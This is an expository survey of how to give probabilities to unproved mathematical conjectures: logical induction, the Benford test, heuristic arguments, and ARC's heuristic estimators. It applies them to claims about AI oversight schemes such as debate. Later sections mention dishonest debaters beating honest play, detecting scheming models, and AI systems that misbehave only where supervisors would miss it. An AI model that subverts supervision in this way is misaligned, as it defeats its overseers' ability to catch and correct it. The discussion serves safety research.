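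Gaifman also showed that every coherent assignment of credences is a weighted mixture of completions, where a completion is a consistent way of deciding every sentence the axioms leave undecided. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the completions in which it is true. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) describes a coherent assignment as the state of knowledge somebody might reach after thinking forever.

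No program can calculate coherent credences over arithmetic to any requested accuracy, however long it runs. If one could, a computer could use it to generate a complete and consistent extension of arithmetic, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem, as Rosser strengthened it in 1936, rules out. The computer would go through all the sentences in order. For each one, it would calculate the probability that the sentence is true together with everything accepted so far, and then the same probability for its negation. These two probabilities add up to the probability of everything accepted so far, which is above zero, so at least one of them is above zero. A sufficiently accurate calculation will find one that is, and the computer would accept the corresponding sentence or negation. The accepted sentences never contradict each other, because a contradiction has probability 0, and they include every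 theorem, because the negation of a theorem also has probability 0.

A program can still approach coherent credences, even though it can never determine how close it is. Abram Demski proposed a way of doing this in 2012, and *Inductive Coherence* describes a variant. A random process repeatedly picks a computer program, with each extra bit of length halving the program's chance of selection, and treats its output as a list of claims. If the claims are consistent with the axioms and with everything accepted so far, the process accepts them; otherwise it discards them. This continues forever. The probability of a sentence is the chance that the process eventually accepts it, so simple theories get more weight than complicated ones. Nobody can carry out the process exactly, because no program can always tell whether a set of sentences is consistent. But a program can search for contradictions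 for longer and longer, and revise its estimates as it finds them.

An approximation that is coherent in the limit can still be useless at every earlier stage. For example, if a slow program outputs either 0 or 1, an approximation could give probability 1 to both outputs until someone runs the program. This doesn't help a developer who wants a probability before there is a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore added a condition on the earlier stages. Suppose a fast program can list groups of three sentences, where exactly one sentence in each group is provably true. Then the probabilities at stage n for the nth group must add up to nearly 1 once n is large, even if the proofs are too long to find by then. Their variant of Demski's method meets this condition, though computing a single probability may take exponential time or worse.

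In 2013, Marcus Hutter and co-authors proposed that the credence in a claim of the form "every number has this property" should approach 1 as the reasoner verifies more and more cases. Gaifman had also suggested this, and it fits how mathematicians talk about conjectures that have survived a long computer search. Hutter and co-authors defined a distribution that meets this requirement, but Sawin and Demski proved in the same year that no program can approximate it, even in the limit. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, who introduced logical induction in 2016, no program can approximate any credences that meet the requirement, stay strictly between 0 and 1 for undecided sentences, and satisfy even a weak form of coherence.

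A fully coherent reasoner who becomes certain of every universal claim whose cases all hold will be certain of every true statement of the form "for every x". She can then treat those statements as verified cases of more complicated ones, and so on, until she gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic. No program can converge on all the truths of arithmetic, so any computable predictor has to give something up. Logical induction gives up the guarantee of becoming certain of a universal claim whose cases all hold.

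### The Benford test

A reasoner can have coherent beliefs without giving a distant digit of π a one in ten chance of being a 7. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) proposed a test of whether an algorithm can find such probabilities within a time limit. The test uses a sequence that begins with 27 and 7,625,597,484,987 (which is 3²⁷). The third number is a tower of about 7.6 trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below, and later numbers are far larger. Nobody is ever likely to know the first digit of the third number. But every number in the sequence is a power of 3, and powers of 3 provably follow Benford's law, so a share log₁₀(1 + 1/d) of them begin with the digit d. This share is about 0.301 for d = 1. An algorithm passes if its probability that the nth number begins with a 1 converges to that share as n grows.

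A programmer could pass this test by typing 0.301 into the program. The generalised test therefore covers every sequence of sentences whose truth values look like flips of a biased coin, meaning that no short and fast program can pick out a subsequence in which the share of true sentences differs from the coin's bias by more than chance would allow. The Benford sequence is only conjectured to have this property.

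The 2015 algorithm that passes the generalised test decides mechanically which claims count as similar. It treats every short program as defining a class of sentences. A probability is good for a sentence if, for every class that contains the sentence, some simple class also contains it and the settled sentences in both classes are true at close to that rate. This is how an algorithm would discover that, for a number near 10¹⁰⁰, it should look at odd numbers rather than all whole numbers.

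The algorithm has an explicit time bound, which is rare in this literature. Assigning a probability to sentence number N takes on the order of T(N) × N⁴ × log T(N) steps, where T(N) is the time allowed for checking a proof or running one of the short programs. For N = 1,000, the factor N⁴ alone is a trillion. The algorithm also considers only programs of fewer than log₂ N bits, so it would ignore a class that takes 100 characters, or 800 bits, to define until N passed 2⁸⁰⁰, which is about 10²⁴¹. Garrabrant and colleagues left open whether any algorithm could pass the generalised test and also converge to coherent probabilities. Logical induction has a version of both properties, but without the time bound.

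### The market in logical induction

Logical induction replaces the long list of rules with a single requirement about betting. A deductive process supplies the facts as a finite set of sentences that grows over time. On day n, for example, the set might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Garrabrant and colleagues also suggest picturing the process as a database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs. A market is a program that sets a daily price, for every sentence, on a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true.

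A trader is a program that decides each day which sentences to buy or sell shares of, and how many, given that day's prices and all earlier ones. It is efficiently computable if the time it needs on day n is polynomial in n. Its orders must also change continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price can't flip a large order from buying to selling.

A trader's success depends on the value of its cash and shares in every world that is still plausible. A plausible world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence that is consistent with the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" and with everything the deductive process has released so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all plausible worlds, are bounded below but not above. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

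Valuing shares this way partly deals with bets that never pay out. Suppose the axioms prove that at least one of A and B is true but settle neither. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents each and ten of B at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. Once the deductive process releases "A or B", these shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. The trader then counts as at least $5 ahead, even though neither A nor B will ever be proved. If the market kept offering those prices, the trader could exploit it.

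Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists by constructing one. The construction lists every efficiently computable trader by pairing every program with every time limit. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any order that could take a copy past its budget in some plausible world. Finally, it pools all the copies into one trader, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b), so the pool can never lose more than $2 in total.

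The remaining step is to choose each day's prices so that the pool can't profit. Consider a rule that adds to each price the number of shares the pool would order at those prices, counting sales as negative, and cuts off any result above 1 or below 0. The rule is continuous because every trader's orders are, so by Brouwer's fixed point theorem it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the pool buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't make money. The algorithm searches for fractions close enough to the fixed point that the pool gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world, which comes to less than $1 over all time. No trader can exploit the market, because one of its copies would then make unlimited gains, and so would the pool.

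The continuity rule matters because of sentences about the market itself. One example is "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If traders could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise, they would trade at every price. If their orders must change continuously with the price, there is always a price at which they neither buy nor sell. A logical inductor learns to price such sentences very close to 50 cents.

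### Distant digits of π

Let the nth sentence be that a certain digit of π is a 7. Garrabrant and colleagues choose the digit's position with the Ackermann function, which grows so fast with n that nobody can compute the digit by day n, even though the sentence itself is quick to write down.

Suppose only two traders are active, and p is the price of the nth sentence on day n. Trader A treats all ten digits as equally likely and orders 9 × (0.1 − p) shares. Trader B has less money, bets as if 7s make up half the digits, and orders 0.5 − p shares. Their orders add up to 1.4 − 10p, which is zero at p = 0.14, so the price is 14 cents. At this price B buys 0.36 shares from A. If one digit in ten is a 7, B loses 0.36 × (0.14 − 0.10), or about 1.4 cents per digit on average. If B has a budget of $1 and, for simplicity, the traders settle each digit before betting on the next, B runs out of money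 after about 70 digits. The price then falls to 10 cents.

The real market contains every efficient trader, including any that can spot a pattern in the digits. If no efficient trader can spot one, the price of the nth sentence on day n converges to 0.1. Each sentence's own price later goes to 0 or 1, once the deductive process has worked out the digit. Everyone thinks the digits have no such pattern, but nobody has proved even that 7s make up a tenth of the digits of π, let alone that no efficient method can predict them, so the theorem does not establish that 0.1 is the right price.

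### What the theorems guarantee, and when

The theorems below hold for every logical inductor whose axioms are consistent and whose deductive process eventually rules out exactly what contradicts those axioms. A sequence of sentences is efficiently computable if a program can output the nth sentence in time polynomial in n. A sentence is decidable if the axioms prove or refute it.

- On limiting coherence, the price of every sentence converges, and the limiting prices satisfy Gaifman's conditions. This holds for all sentences, decidable or not.
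- On timely learning, take any efficiently computable sequence of theorems. The price of the nth theorem on day n converges to 1, however long the proofs are. For an efficiently computable sequence of refutable sentences, it converges to 0.
- On calibration, take an efficiently computable sequence of decidable sentences and a band of prices from a to b. Suppose that the day-n price of the nth sentence falls in the band infinitely often. (Sentences near the edges count only in part, and the total count must be infinite.) If the share of true sentences among these converges, it converges to a value in the band. If it does not converge, it still returns arbitrarily close to some value in the band infinitely often.
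- On unbiasedness, take the same kind of sequence and give the sentences weights between 0 and 1 that have an infinite sum. An efficient program must be able to compute the weights, which may depend continuously on past and present prices. If the weighted average gap between price and truth converges, it converges to 0. If not, it still returns arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often.
- Unbiasedness given feedback needs one more condition. The weights must be zero except on a schedule of days that is itself quick to compute, and a program must be able to settle each sentence on the schedule in time proportional to the date of the next. The weighted average gap then converges to 0 in every case.

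The proof of timely learning shows how the betting requirement does its work. Imagine a trader that waits until the price of the nth theorem on day n is below 99 cents and buys one share. It holds the share until the deductive process has proved the theorem, takes the $1 and starts again. It never has more than a dollar at risk and makes at least a cent each time. If the price dipped below 99 cents infinitely often, this trader would exploit the market, so from some day on it never does. The same argument works for any threshold below $1. (The full proof smooths the trader's orders to make them continuous.)

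This result means that the prices can become accurate arbitrarily long before the proofs are found. Suppose that a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms cannot prove this in general. The only way to prove it for input n may be to run the program, which could take longer than the age of the universe. For all large enough n, a logical inductor will still be nearly certain by day n that the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2.

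Unbiasedness is a stronger property than calibration. If too few of the claims that a forecaster puts at 0.8 are true, she can improve her calibration by also giving 0.8 to a few claims she knows are true. The weights in the unbiasedness theorem can select claims by any criterion that an efficient program can compute, so a bias on such a subset would violate unbiasedness even if it cancels out across all the claims she puts at 0.8.

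The conditions on convergence are needed because claims can be correlated. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence of sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in each cluster are either all true or all false, depending on whether some distant digit of π is even, so the sensible probability for each sentence is 0.5. Suppose the first two clusters are false, the third is true and the fourth is false. After the third cluster, 100 of 111 sentences are true, or 90%. After the fourth, 100 of 1,111 are true, or 9%. A forecaster who said 0.5 throughout would look badly calibrated both times, even though her forecasts were sensible. Claims about oversight schemes may well come in clusters like this. For example, if one way of limiting an argument's sensitivity were enough to stop obfuscated arguments, a dozen claims about different protocols might all be true.

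Only limiting coherence applies to undecidable claims. A logical inductor's probability for an undecidable sentence converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. That value differs from both 0 and 1 by at least a constant times 2^(−k), where k is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the sentence. No theorem relates the value to whether the sentence is true. If the no-coincidence conjecture is independent of the usual axioms, as the Alignment Research Center thinks it may be, a logical inductor's probability for it would also converge to a value between 0 and 1, and there would be no grounds for calling that value calibrated.

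### No guarantee on any given day

All these results are asymptotic. For any tolerance, there is a day after which the prices stay within it, but the results don't identify that day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one even if its prices are changed arbitrarily on any finite number of days, for example by setting every price on day 23 to zero. So even if we proved that a predictor is a logical inductor, we would learn nothing about the price it gave on any particular day.

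A better analysis of the algorithm couldn't fill this gap in general. Suppose a computable formula gave, for every sentence and every tolerance, a day after which the price would be within that tolerance of 1 if the sentence was provable. Then a program could decide whether any sentence is a theorem by searching in parallel for a proof and for a day past the formula's deadline on which the price was still too low. The first search would succeed for every theorem, and the second for every other sentence, because the price of a non-theorem converges to something below 1. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of arithmetic, so there is no such formula. Useful bounds may still exist for narrower families of sentences, and how the speed of convergence trades off against running time is an open question in the 2016 paper.

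The theorems also concern sequences of claims, whereas a developer usually has just one conjecture. She can apply them to it by repeating it every day, since a constant sequence is efficiently computable. But then timely learning guarantees only that if the conjecture is provable, the probability assigned to it will eventually approach 1, which she could also achieve by waiting for the proof. She could instead place the conjecture in a sequence of similar ones, but a logical inductor can be wrong about any finite number of them, including hers.

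Some conjectures do come with a natural sequence of sentences. Suppose somebody proposes an algorithm V for checking explanations of circuits and claims that V works for circuits of every size. For each size n, "V works for circuits of size n" is a decidable sentence that is quick to write down. If V always works, a logical inductor will learn to give the sentence for size n a probability near 1 by day n. But if the general claim is undecidable, the inductor's probability for it will stay below 1, however many sizes have been checked. Sawin and Demski showed that this limitation is a consequence of being computable.

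### Running cost and what a practical predictor could borrow

Garrabrant and colleagues give no running time for their algorithm. They call the running time "underspecified" because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and the candidate prices, and elsewhere they describe it as abysmal. The algorithm is slow because, to find the prices for a single day, it tries finite lists of sentences and prices one by one until one works. To keep traders within their budgets, it also checks every way of marking the relevant sentences true or false that agrees with what is already proved. For 100 sentences, there are up to 1.3 × 10³⁰ ways. A user also can't direct the algorithm to focus on one conjecture, because it has no mechanism for choosing which sentences to work on.

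Logical induction can be defended on the grounds that it was never meant for practical use. Its creators compare it with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. Nobody can run that either, but the idea of combining many experts and rewarding the accurate ones is now common in machine learning. The definition of an efficient trader is also flexible. If traders were limited to linear time, the same construction would give a market that needs less computation but misses more patterns. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, applies a related idea to agents that make repeated decisions, including bets on remote digits of π. These agents keep testing every efficiently computable hypothesis and follow those that deliver the rewards they predict. Like logical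 induction, this theory describes behaviour in the long run.

Self-consistency is the easiest part of logical induction for a practical predictor to borrow. A logical inductor learns to respect logical relations between sentences it can't yet settle. If a fast program can list groups of sentences with exactly one true sentence in each, the inductor's day-n prices for the nth group add up to nearly 1 for large n. A trader can enforce this without knowing which sentence is true, and we can check a language model's answers the same way. For instance, if a polynomial-time method can construct Bob in prover-estimator debate, then Bob's circuit can be of polynomial size, because the method wouldn't have time to write down a larger one. A model that gave the first claim 0.3 and the second 0.2 would be making a mistake. Someone could sell it a $1 share of the first for 30 cents and buy a $1 share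 of the second from it for 20, making at least 10 cents whatever happens, because the second share pays whenever the first does.

Such checks find errors with little effort and don't require resolved conjectures, but passing them is weak evidence of accuracy. A model that gave 0.5 to every claim and 0.5 to its negation would pass the simplest check perfectly without distinguishing true claims from false ones. A logical inductor is accurate as well as consistent only because its market also contains traders that profit from every other kind of error.

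Learning from many resolved cases is harder to apply to alignment claims. The only theorem that guarantees unbiased forecasts without any assumption about how the truth values behave requires feedback on every claim, and requires it before the next forecast is due. Feedback on every claim avoids the bias that arises when false conjectures get settled sooner than true ones. Claims about oversight schemes meet neither requirement, since many stay open for years and some may stay open forever. A predictor could get fast, complete feedback on claims that a computer can settle, such as whether a protocol works for all circuits with a handful of gates. But no theorem guarantees that a predictor that is unbiased on those claims will also be unbiased on the open conjectures, because the open conjectures are a subset without good feedback.

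Even a fast logical inductor would give a developer a probability without explaining it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, concede that the way it updates its beliefs is not very transparent. A probability of 0.8 for a debate conjecture would result from competition among a vast number of small programs, and the developer could not check whether any of them was relying on sound reasoning.

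### Calibration to the mathematical community

David Wolpert and David Kinney define good mathematical reasoning without referring to a fixed set of axioms. In *Stochastic Mathematical Systems* (2022), they model a mathematician as a random process that generates questions and answers, and the whole mathematical community as another such process. A mathematician is calibrated if the probabilities of her answers match those of the answers the community would give in the infinite long run.

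The two standards should agree on most claims, since the community accepts what follows from the usual axioms. They differ on undecidable claims, for which logical induction has no right answer. The community might one day adopt a new axiom that settles one of these claims, and a forecaster could be calibrated about that. If the community stayed divided forever, the correct credence under Wolpert and Kinney's standard could be strictly between 0 and 1, whereas the axioms only ever give 0 or 1 for a decidable claim.

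They also differ in how they handle mistakes. Logical induction assumes an error-free source of proofs, because its deductive process never retracts a sentence. The actual literature contains errors, and a market that paid out on publication would have paid out on the flawed preprint about prover-estimator debate. Wolpert and Kinney's standard allows for such errors because it refers to the community's eventual answers rather than its present ones. But it assumes that a claim gets enough attention for the community to eventually correct its errors. That is less safe to assume for theorems about debate, which few people check, than for the Riemann hypothesis.

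Wolpert and Kinney also derive conditions under which additional lines of evidence for a claim should increase confidence in it. Logical induction gives no result as direct about a single conjecture. But Wolpert and Kinney's standard depends on the community's answers in the infinite long run, which nobody can observe. It therefore defines what would make a credence of 0.8 correct without giving any way to arrive at that credence or check it today.

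## Estimating truth from the structure of a claim

A logical inductor outputs probabilities without reasons, but mathematicians who believe an unproved conjecture usually have reasons, which they find by examining the claim itself. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Most number theorists believe it, on four kinds of evidence. Tomás Oliveira e Silva and co-authors have checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ by computer. In 2013 Harald Helfgott proved that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes, which would follow from Goldbach's conjecture because subtracting 3 from such a number leaves an even number above 2. In 1965 David Hayes proved an analogue for polynomials. And if the primes were scattered at random with their known density, large even numbers would be sums of two primes in a great many ways.

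### Pólya's patterns and Franklin's logical probability

In 1954 the mathematician George Pólya reduced such evidence to a few patterns. In the basic one, which the cone formula also uses, a claim A becomes more credible when its consequence B turns out to be true, and the new credence is P(A)/P(B). Someone who gave Goldbach's conjecture 0.8 and the three-prime claim 0.95 should have raised the first to 0.8/0.95, or about 0.84, on accepting Helfgott's proof of the second. Had they given the three-prime claim only 0.85, the new credence would have been about 0.94. A proved consequence raises credence most when people had doubted it, and few doubted this one, since Ivan Vinogradov had proved it for all sufficiently large odd numbers in 1937.

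Pólya treats an analogy as evidence to the extent that both claims might be true for the same reason. Hayes's proof uses a method for writing down polynomials that can't be factored. Nobody has a comparable method for primes, so his theorem is weak support for the analogous claim about primes.

Pólya thought his patterns determine which way a credence should move, but not how far. The philosopher James Franklin defends a stronger view, which goes back to John Maynard Keynes, that how far evidence supports a conjecture is a matter of logic, as objective as whether premises entail a conclusion. Franklin argues that checked cases support claims about numbers even though arithmetic could not have been otherwise. That support therefore can't depend on nature happening to be regular, as a sceptic can say it does in physics. This is a decent argument that there is a right credence, but it provides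 no method for calculating one. Alan Baker, another philosopher, doubts that checked cases alone give much support at all, because every number anyone has checked is tiny compared with almost all the rest.

A calculation supports Baker. Suppose someone gives a conjecture a probability of 0.5 and thinks that, if it is false, the smallest counterexample is equally likely to have any number of digits from 1 to 100. Checking every number below a million without finding a counterexample rules out six of the hundred possibilities, so her credence rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.94), or 0.515. Checking every number of up to 18 digits would raise it only to 0.55.

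The random model makes the checks on Goldbach's conjecture far stronger evidence than that. There are 250,000 ways to write a million as a sum of two odd numbers. An odd number near a million is prime with probability about 2/ln(10⁶), or 0.145. If the two numbers in each sum are prime independently of each other, about 5,240 of the sums should consist of two primes. The true count is 5,402. The conjecture therefore holds at a million with thousands of sums to spare, and the margin grows for larger numbers. On this model, any counterexample would almost certainly be small, and computers have already checked the small numbers.

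### The presumption of independence

The calculation multiplied two probabilities without proof that the two events are independent. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) is about this step. Its rule is to treat two quantities as independent until somebody points out a connection, and then to revise the estimate. The rule comes from common practice, which Terence Tao had described similarly in 2012.

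Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A whole number near N is prime with probability 1/ln N, so for x near N, x and x + 2 are presumably both prime with probability 1/ln² N. Adding this up over all numbers gives an infinite total, so the estimated probability that there are infinitely many twin primes is 1. But the same method also gives 1 for pairs of primes that differ by 1, and the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The method also underestimates how common twin primes are. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is odd too, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a typical number of its size. Together with similar corrections for other divisors, this raises the estimated number of twin primes by about 30%.

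Christiano and colleagues distinguish two ways for such an estimate to be wrong. The first is chance. For example, about one pair of twin primes should lie between 10,000 and 10,100, but there are four. The second is defeasibility, meaning that a connection nobody has noticed may change the answer completely. The calculated probabilities cover only chance.

Random models also lack a formal rule for telling which questions they can answer correctly. Harald Cramér's 1936 model puts each whole number x above 2 into a random set with probability 1/ln x, and a claim about primes is considered plausible if it holds for nearly all such sets. Mathematicians generally trust the model for broad questions about how primes are distributed, but in 1985 Helmut Maier proved that it is wrong about how many primes certain short intervals contain.

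### Two equations

In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive whole numbers. To estimate the number of solutions with d between N and 2N, we can count the triples (a, b, c), ignoring order, whose fourth powers sum to between N⁴ and (2N)⁴. There are about 0.95N³. Near N⁴, about one number in 4N³ is a fourth power, and near (2N)⁴, about one in 32N³. Averaged over the triples, the chance that a number of this size is a fourth power is about one in 13.5N³. If sums of three fourth powers are as likely to be fourth powers as other numbers of their size, the expected number of solutions is 0.95/13.5, or about 0.07.

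Each doubling of N gives eight times as many triples but makes fourth powers one eighth as common, so it adds another 0.07 expected solutions regardless of N. The expected total grows without limit, and if different sizes are also independent, a solution exists with probability 1.

The estimate also shows that a long search could prove little. By 1967 Lander, Parkin and Selfridge had ruled out every d up to 220,000, which covers about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ triples. But that range spans fewer than 18 doublings of d and has about 1.25 expected solutions, so the search had a 29% chance (e^−1.25) of finding nothing even if the estimate was right. Noam Elkies found a solution in 1988. Roger Frye then found the smallest, 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴, whose d is less than twice the 1967 limit.

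For a³ + b³ = c³, about 1.3N² pairs (a, b) have cubes that sum to between N³ and (2N)³, and on average one in 6.5N² of these sums should be a cube. That gives 0.2 expected solutions per doubling, nearly three times as many as for fourth powers, so there should again be infinitely many solutions. Christiano and colleagues, who count slightly differently, expect about three up to a million, but a search that far finds none. The chance of that is about 5%. Allowing for the fact that any multiple of a solution is also a solution lowers the expected number to 1.8 and raises the chance of finding none to 16%, and few people would give up the estimate over a result that likely.

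Yet the equation has no solutions at all, as Euler himself showed, in a proof with a gap that others filled. The estimate fails because solutions would be related to each other in a way that has nothing to do with multiples. Suppose a³ + b³ = c³, with a larger than b. Then it follows by algebra that

[b(2a³ + b³)]³ + [c(a³ − b³)]³ = [a(a³ + 2b³)]³,

which is another, much larger solution. A single solution would therefore produce an endless family of others, and the presumption that different sizes are independent breaks down. Christiano and colleagues note that, with more careful analysis, every large solution can be traced back to smaller ones by an identity of this kind. If there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the probability drops from 1 to 0.

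For fourth powers, anyone who trusted the estimate over Euler and two centuries of failed searches would have been right. This success is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because Christiano and colleagues chose the example knowing the answer, and Elkies found his solution with the theory of elliptic curves rather than by counting triples. For cubes, the same person would have been just as confident but wrong. A specialist today would be wary of applying the estimate to cubes, since equations of that type are known to have algebraic structure that links their solutions. But a forecaster can allow only for kinds of structure that somebody has already discovered.

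A credence should therefore be less extreme than the estimate. If hidden structure overturns one such argument in twenty, and the conclusion is then false, the right credence is about 0.95, whether the calculation gives 0.999 or 1. Nearly all the remaining doubt comes from that failure rate, which has to be estimated from a record of past arguments. Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and judged that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of them. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, and since the problems are unsolved, it can't show how often such arguments are right.

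### Turning the method into an algorithm

Christiano and colleagues want a program, called a heuristic estimator, to do this kind of reasoning. It takes in a formal statement and a set of arguments about it, written in a formal language, and returns a probability that the statement is true. It can also take an expression for a number and return a best guess at its value. It assesses arguments but doesn't look for them, which is also true of a proof checker. Unlike a proof checker, it always gives an answer, even with no arguments, and each new argument may change that answer.

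Christiano and colleagues estimate by hand the chance that Fermat's equation with fourth powers, a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴, has a solution. The presumption of independence alone gives 2.8%. Checking the case where the larger of a and b is 6 lowers this to 2.3%, and allowing for multiples of solutions lowers it to 1.4%. Allowing for how fourth powers cluster at the low end of each range raises it to 1.7%, and allowing for their remainders on division by 5 raises it to 2.2%. The equation has no solutions, so two of the four valid arguments moved the estimate away from the truth. Christiano and colleagues think this would sometimes happen even with an ideal estimator.

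They ask for six properties:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- Anyone with a proof that X is at least 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of X from being negative, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
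- If no argument gives a reason to connect X and Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their separate estimates.

The conditions about irrelevance and independence are still informal, and in 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met all six. Their best attempt, cumulant propagation, fails only on respect for proofs. It tracks averages and the correlations identified in the arguments it is given, and sets all other correlations to zero. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and someone has pointed out that X and Y have covariance 0.9, as do Y and Z, but hasn't mentioned X and Z. The method takes that missing covariance to be 0, so its estimate for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, although a square can't be negative. Guessing 0.81 for the missing covariance would give a sensible 0.42. For more complicated interactions, they know of no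 repair that avoids an exponential slowdown. Replacing negative answers with zero doesn't help much, because a simple version of that fix breaks the rule about sums.

The failure of this one method does not prove that the six properties conflict. The clearest negative result concerns a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) tried to make this requirement precise in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*. If an estimator expects some unread argument to raise its estimate, it should raise the estimate now. But an estimator could meet that condition by recognising questions about its future estimates and repeating the current one. So they turned to accuracy, which requires that errors average zero over a known distribution of problems and don't correlate with a given set of simpler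 estimates.

Accuracy is closer to what a developer wants from a calibrated forecaster, but achieving it can take a lot of computation. For one fairly simple family of problems, they proved that combining two estimates into an accurate weighted sum is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check. An accurate combination is easy to compute for the permanent of a square grid of numbers, which is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and each column, but it can give impossible values. For a three-by-three grid with a single 1 and eight 0s, the permanent is 0 and the accurate combination gives about −0.0025, even though a grid without negative entries can't have a negative permanent. They found a natural formula that never goes negative on such grids, but it isn't accurate. They concluded that this approach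 to unpredictable errors was unlikely to succeed.

Since 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where this work began, has pursued a narrower conjecture, that an algorithm can match random sampling by exploiting structure. ARC's *Competing with sampling* adds that a short explanation of a neural network should be enough to estimate its average output as accurately as sampling does, in no more time. The algorithm has to be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must deduce its estimate from the network's structure rather than extrapolate from examples. Suppose its starting estimate is 0 and it is then shown that the network outputs 1 on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs. A sampler would estimate the average as 1, but the mechanistic algorithm should answer 100/2ⁿ until it receives an explanation that covers the other inputs.

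This approach is attractive for estimating the probabilities of rare events. If an alarm goes off exactly when three independent conditions hold, each with a chance of one in a million, the probability that it goes off is 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who knows this structure can estimate that probability from about three million samples, whereas direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸. ARC reports algorithms that compete with sampling on several problems with random inputs, including permanents of random matrices, and has since developed more general methods for averages of random products. In a later account of the programme, ARC describes its eventual aim as estimating how often a model would cause a catastrophe and training the model until that estimate is acceptably low.

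One objection in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* is that the search for explanations must reliably pick out scheming without wasting effort on everything else that is irrelevant to a model's performance. In the discussion there, a researcher who has returned to ARC replies that ARC's answers to most such questions are much clearer in 2026 than in 2025. Even if this approach succeeds, it would produce averages over a network's inputs, not a probability for a conjecture about all possible strategies.

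### Random models for strategic players

A random model of the primes works as well as it does because nobody chooses the primes, but claims about oversight schemes typically cover every strategy an opponent might use, and an opponent chooses a strategy because it wins. Suppose a dishonest debater's strategy takes 1,000 bits to describe, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strategies. If each beats honest play with probability 2⁻¹⁰¹⁰, the expected number of winning strategies is about 0.001, and honest play is almost certainly safe. If the probability is 2⁻⁹⁹⁰, the expected number is about 1,000, and at least one strategy almost certainly beats honest play. The two probabilities differ by a factor of about a million, and nobody could estimate such a probability that precisely. Strategies that differ by a few bits also tend to play alike, so they would not win or lose independently.

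Assuming independence can also hide the reason a scheme works. In the debate about counting primes, suppose Alice's total is wrong and she gets the count for each half right 90% of the time. The presumption of independence gives an 81% chance that both halves are right, which would leave Bob nothing to dispute. The real chance is zero, because two correct counts add up to a correct total. Giving an estimator this argument would correct its estimate, but the argument is already most of the proof.

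Complexity theorists have tried a random model on closely related claims. In 1981 Charles Bennett and John Gill imagined a world in which every computer can consult the same enormous table of random answers. They suggested that if a natural claim about computation holds in such a world with probability 1, it should hold in ours. But Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a single prover can convince a weak judge of everything in PSPACE, which is almost surely impossible in the random world. Richard Chang and colleagues published a refutation of the hypothesis on these grounds in 1994. The mistake resembles the one about cubes. Shamir's proof turns logical formulas into polynomials, and a random table has no such algebraic structure.

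Human judgement, treated as a black box, has no such algebraic structure either. The random table may therefore be a better guide to oversight schemes that rely on human answers, which is consistent with the 2025 proof that no single-prover method works for every computation that relies on them. The table is the closest thing oversight has to a Cramér model, and it suits questions about what some protocol can achieve in principle. It helps much less with whether an honest strategy is feasible for debaters with limited computing power, because that depends on how hard particular lies are to refute. The computational no-coincidence conjecture is easier to model because its statement already involves random circuits.

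A developer might instead have two AI systems supply a heuristic estimator with arguments for and against a conjecture. Christiano and colleagues show that this can fail even when every argument is valid. They construct an infinite sum with a finite value and have the two sides take turns revealing terms that favour them. One side's terms are larger and the other's are more frequent, in proportions that make the estimate keep rising forever. They hope that only badly behaved quantities have this problem, but they have no test to identify the ones that do.

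Probabilities are easier to define for a system that has already been trained, because its strategy is fixed and the chance comes from drawing questions at random. The UK AI Security Institute's programme on rare behaviour is about such systems. Rare behaviour matters because a system trying to subvert supervision might misbehave only where its supervisors would miss it. A developer with a good estimate would know how often the system fails on randomly drawn questions, and could be reassured even if the general claim about the scheme is false.

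## What a Bayesian predictor is trained to say about a conjecture

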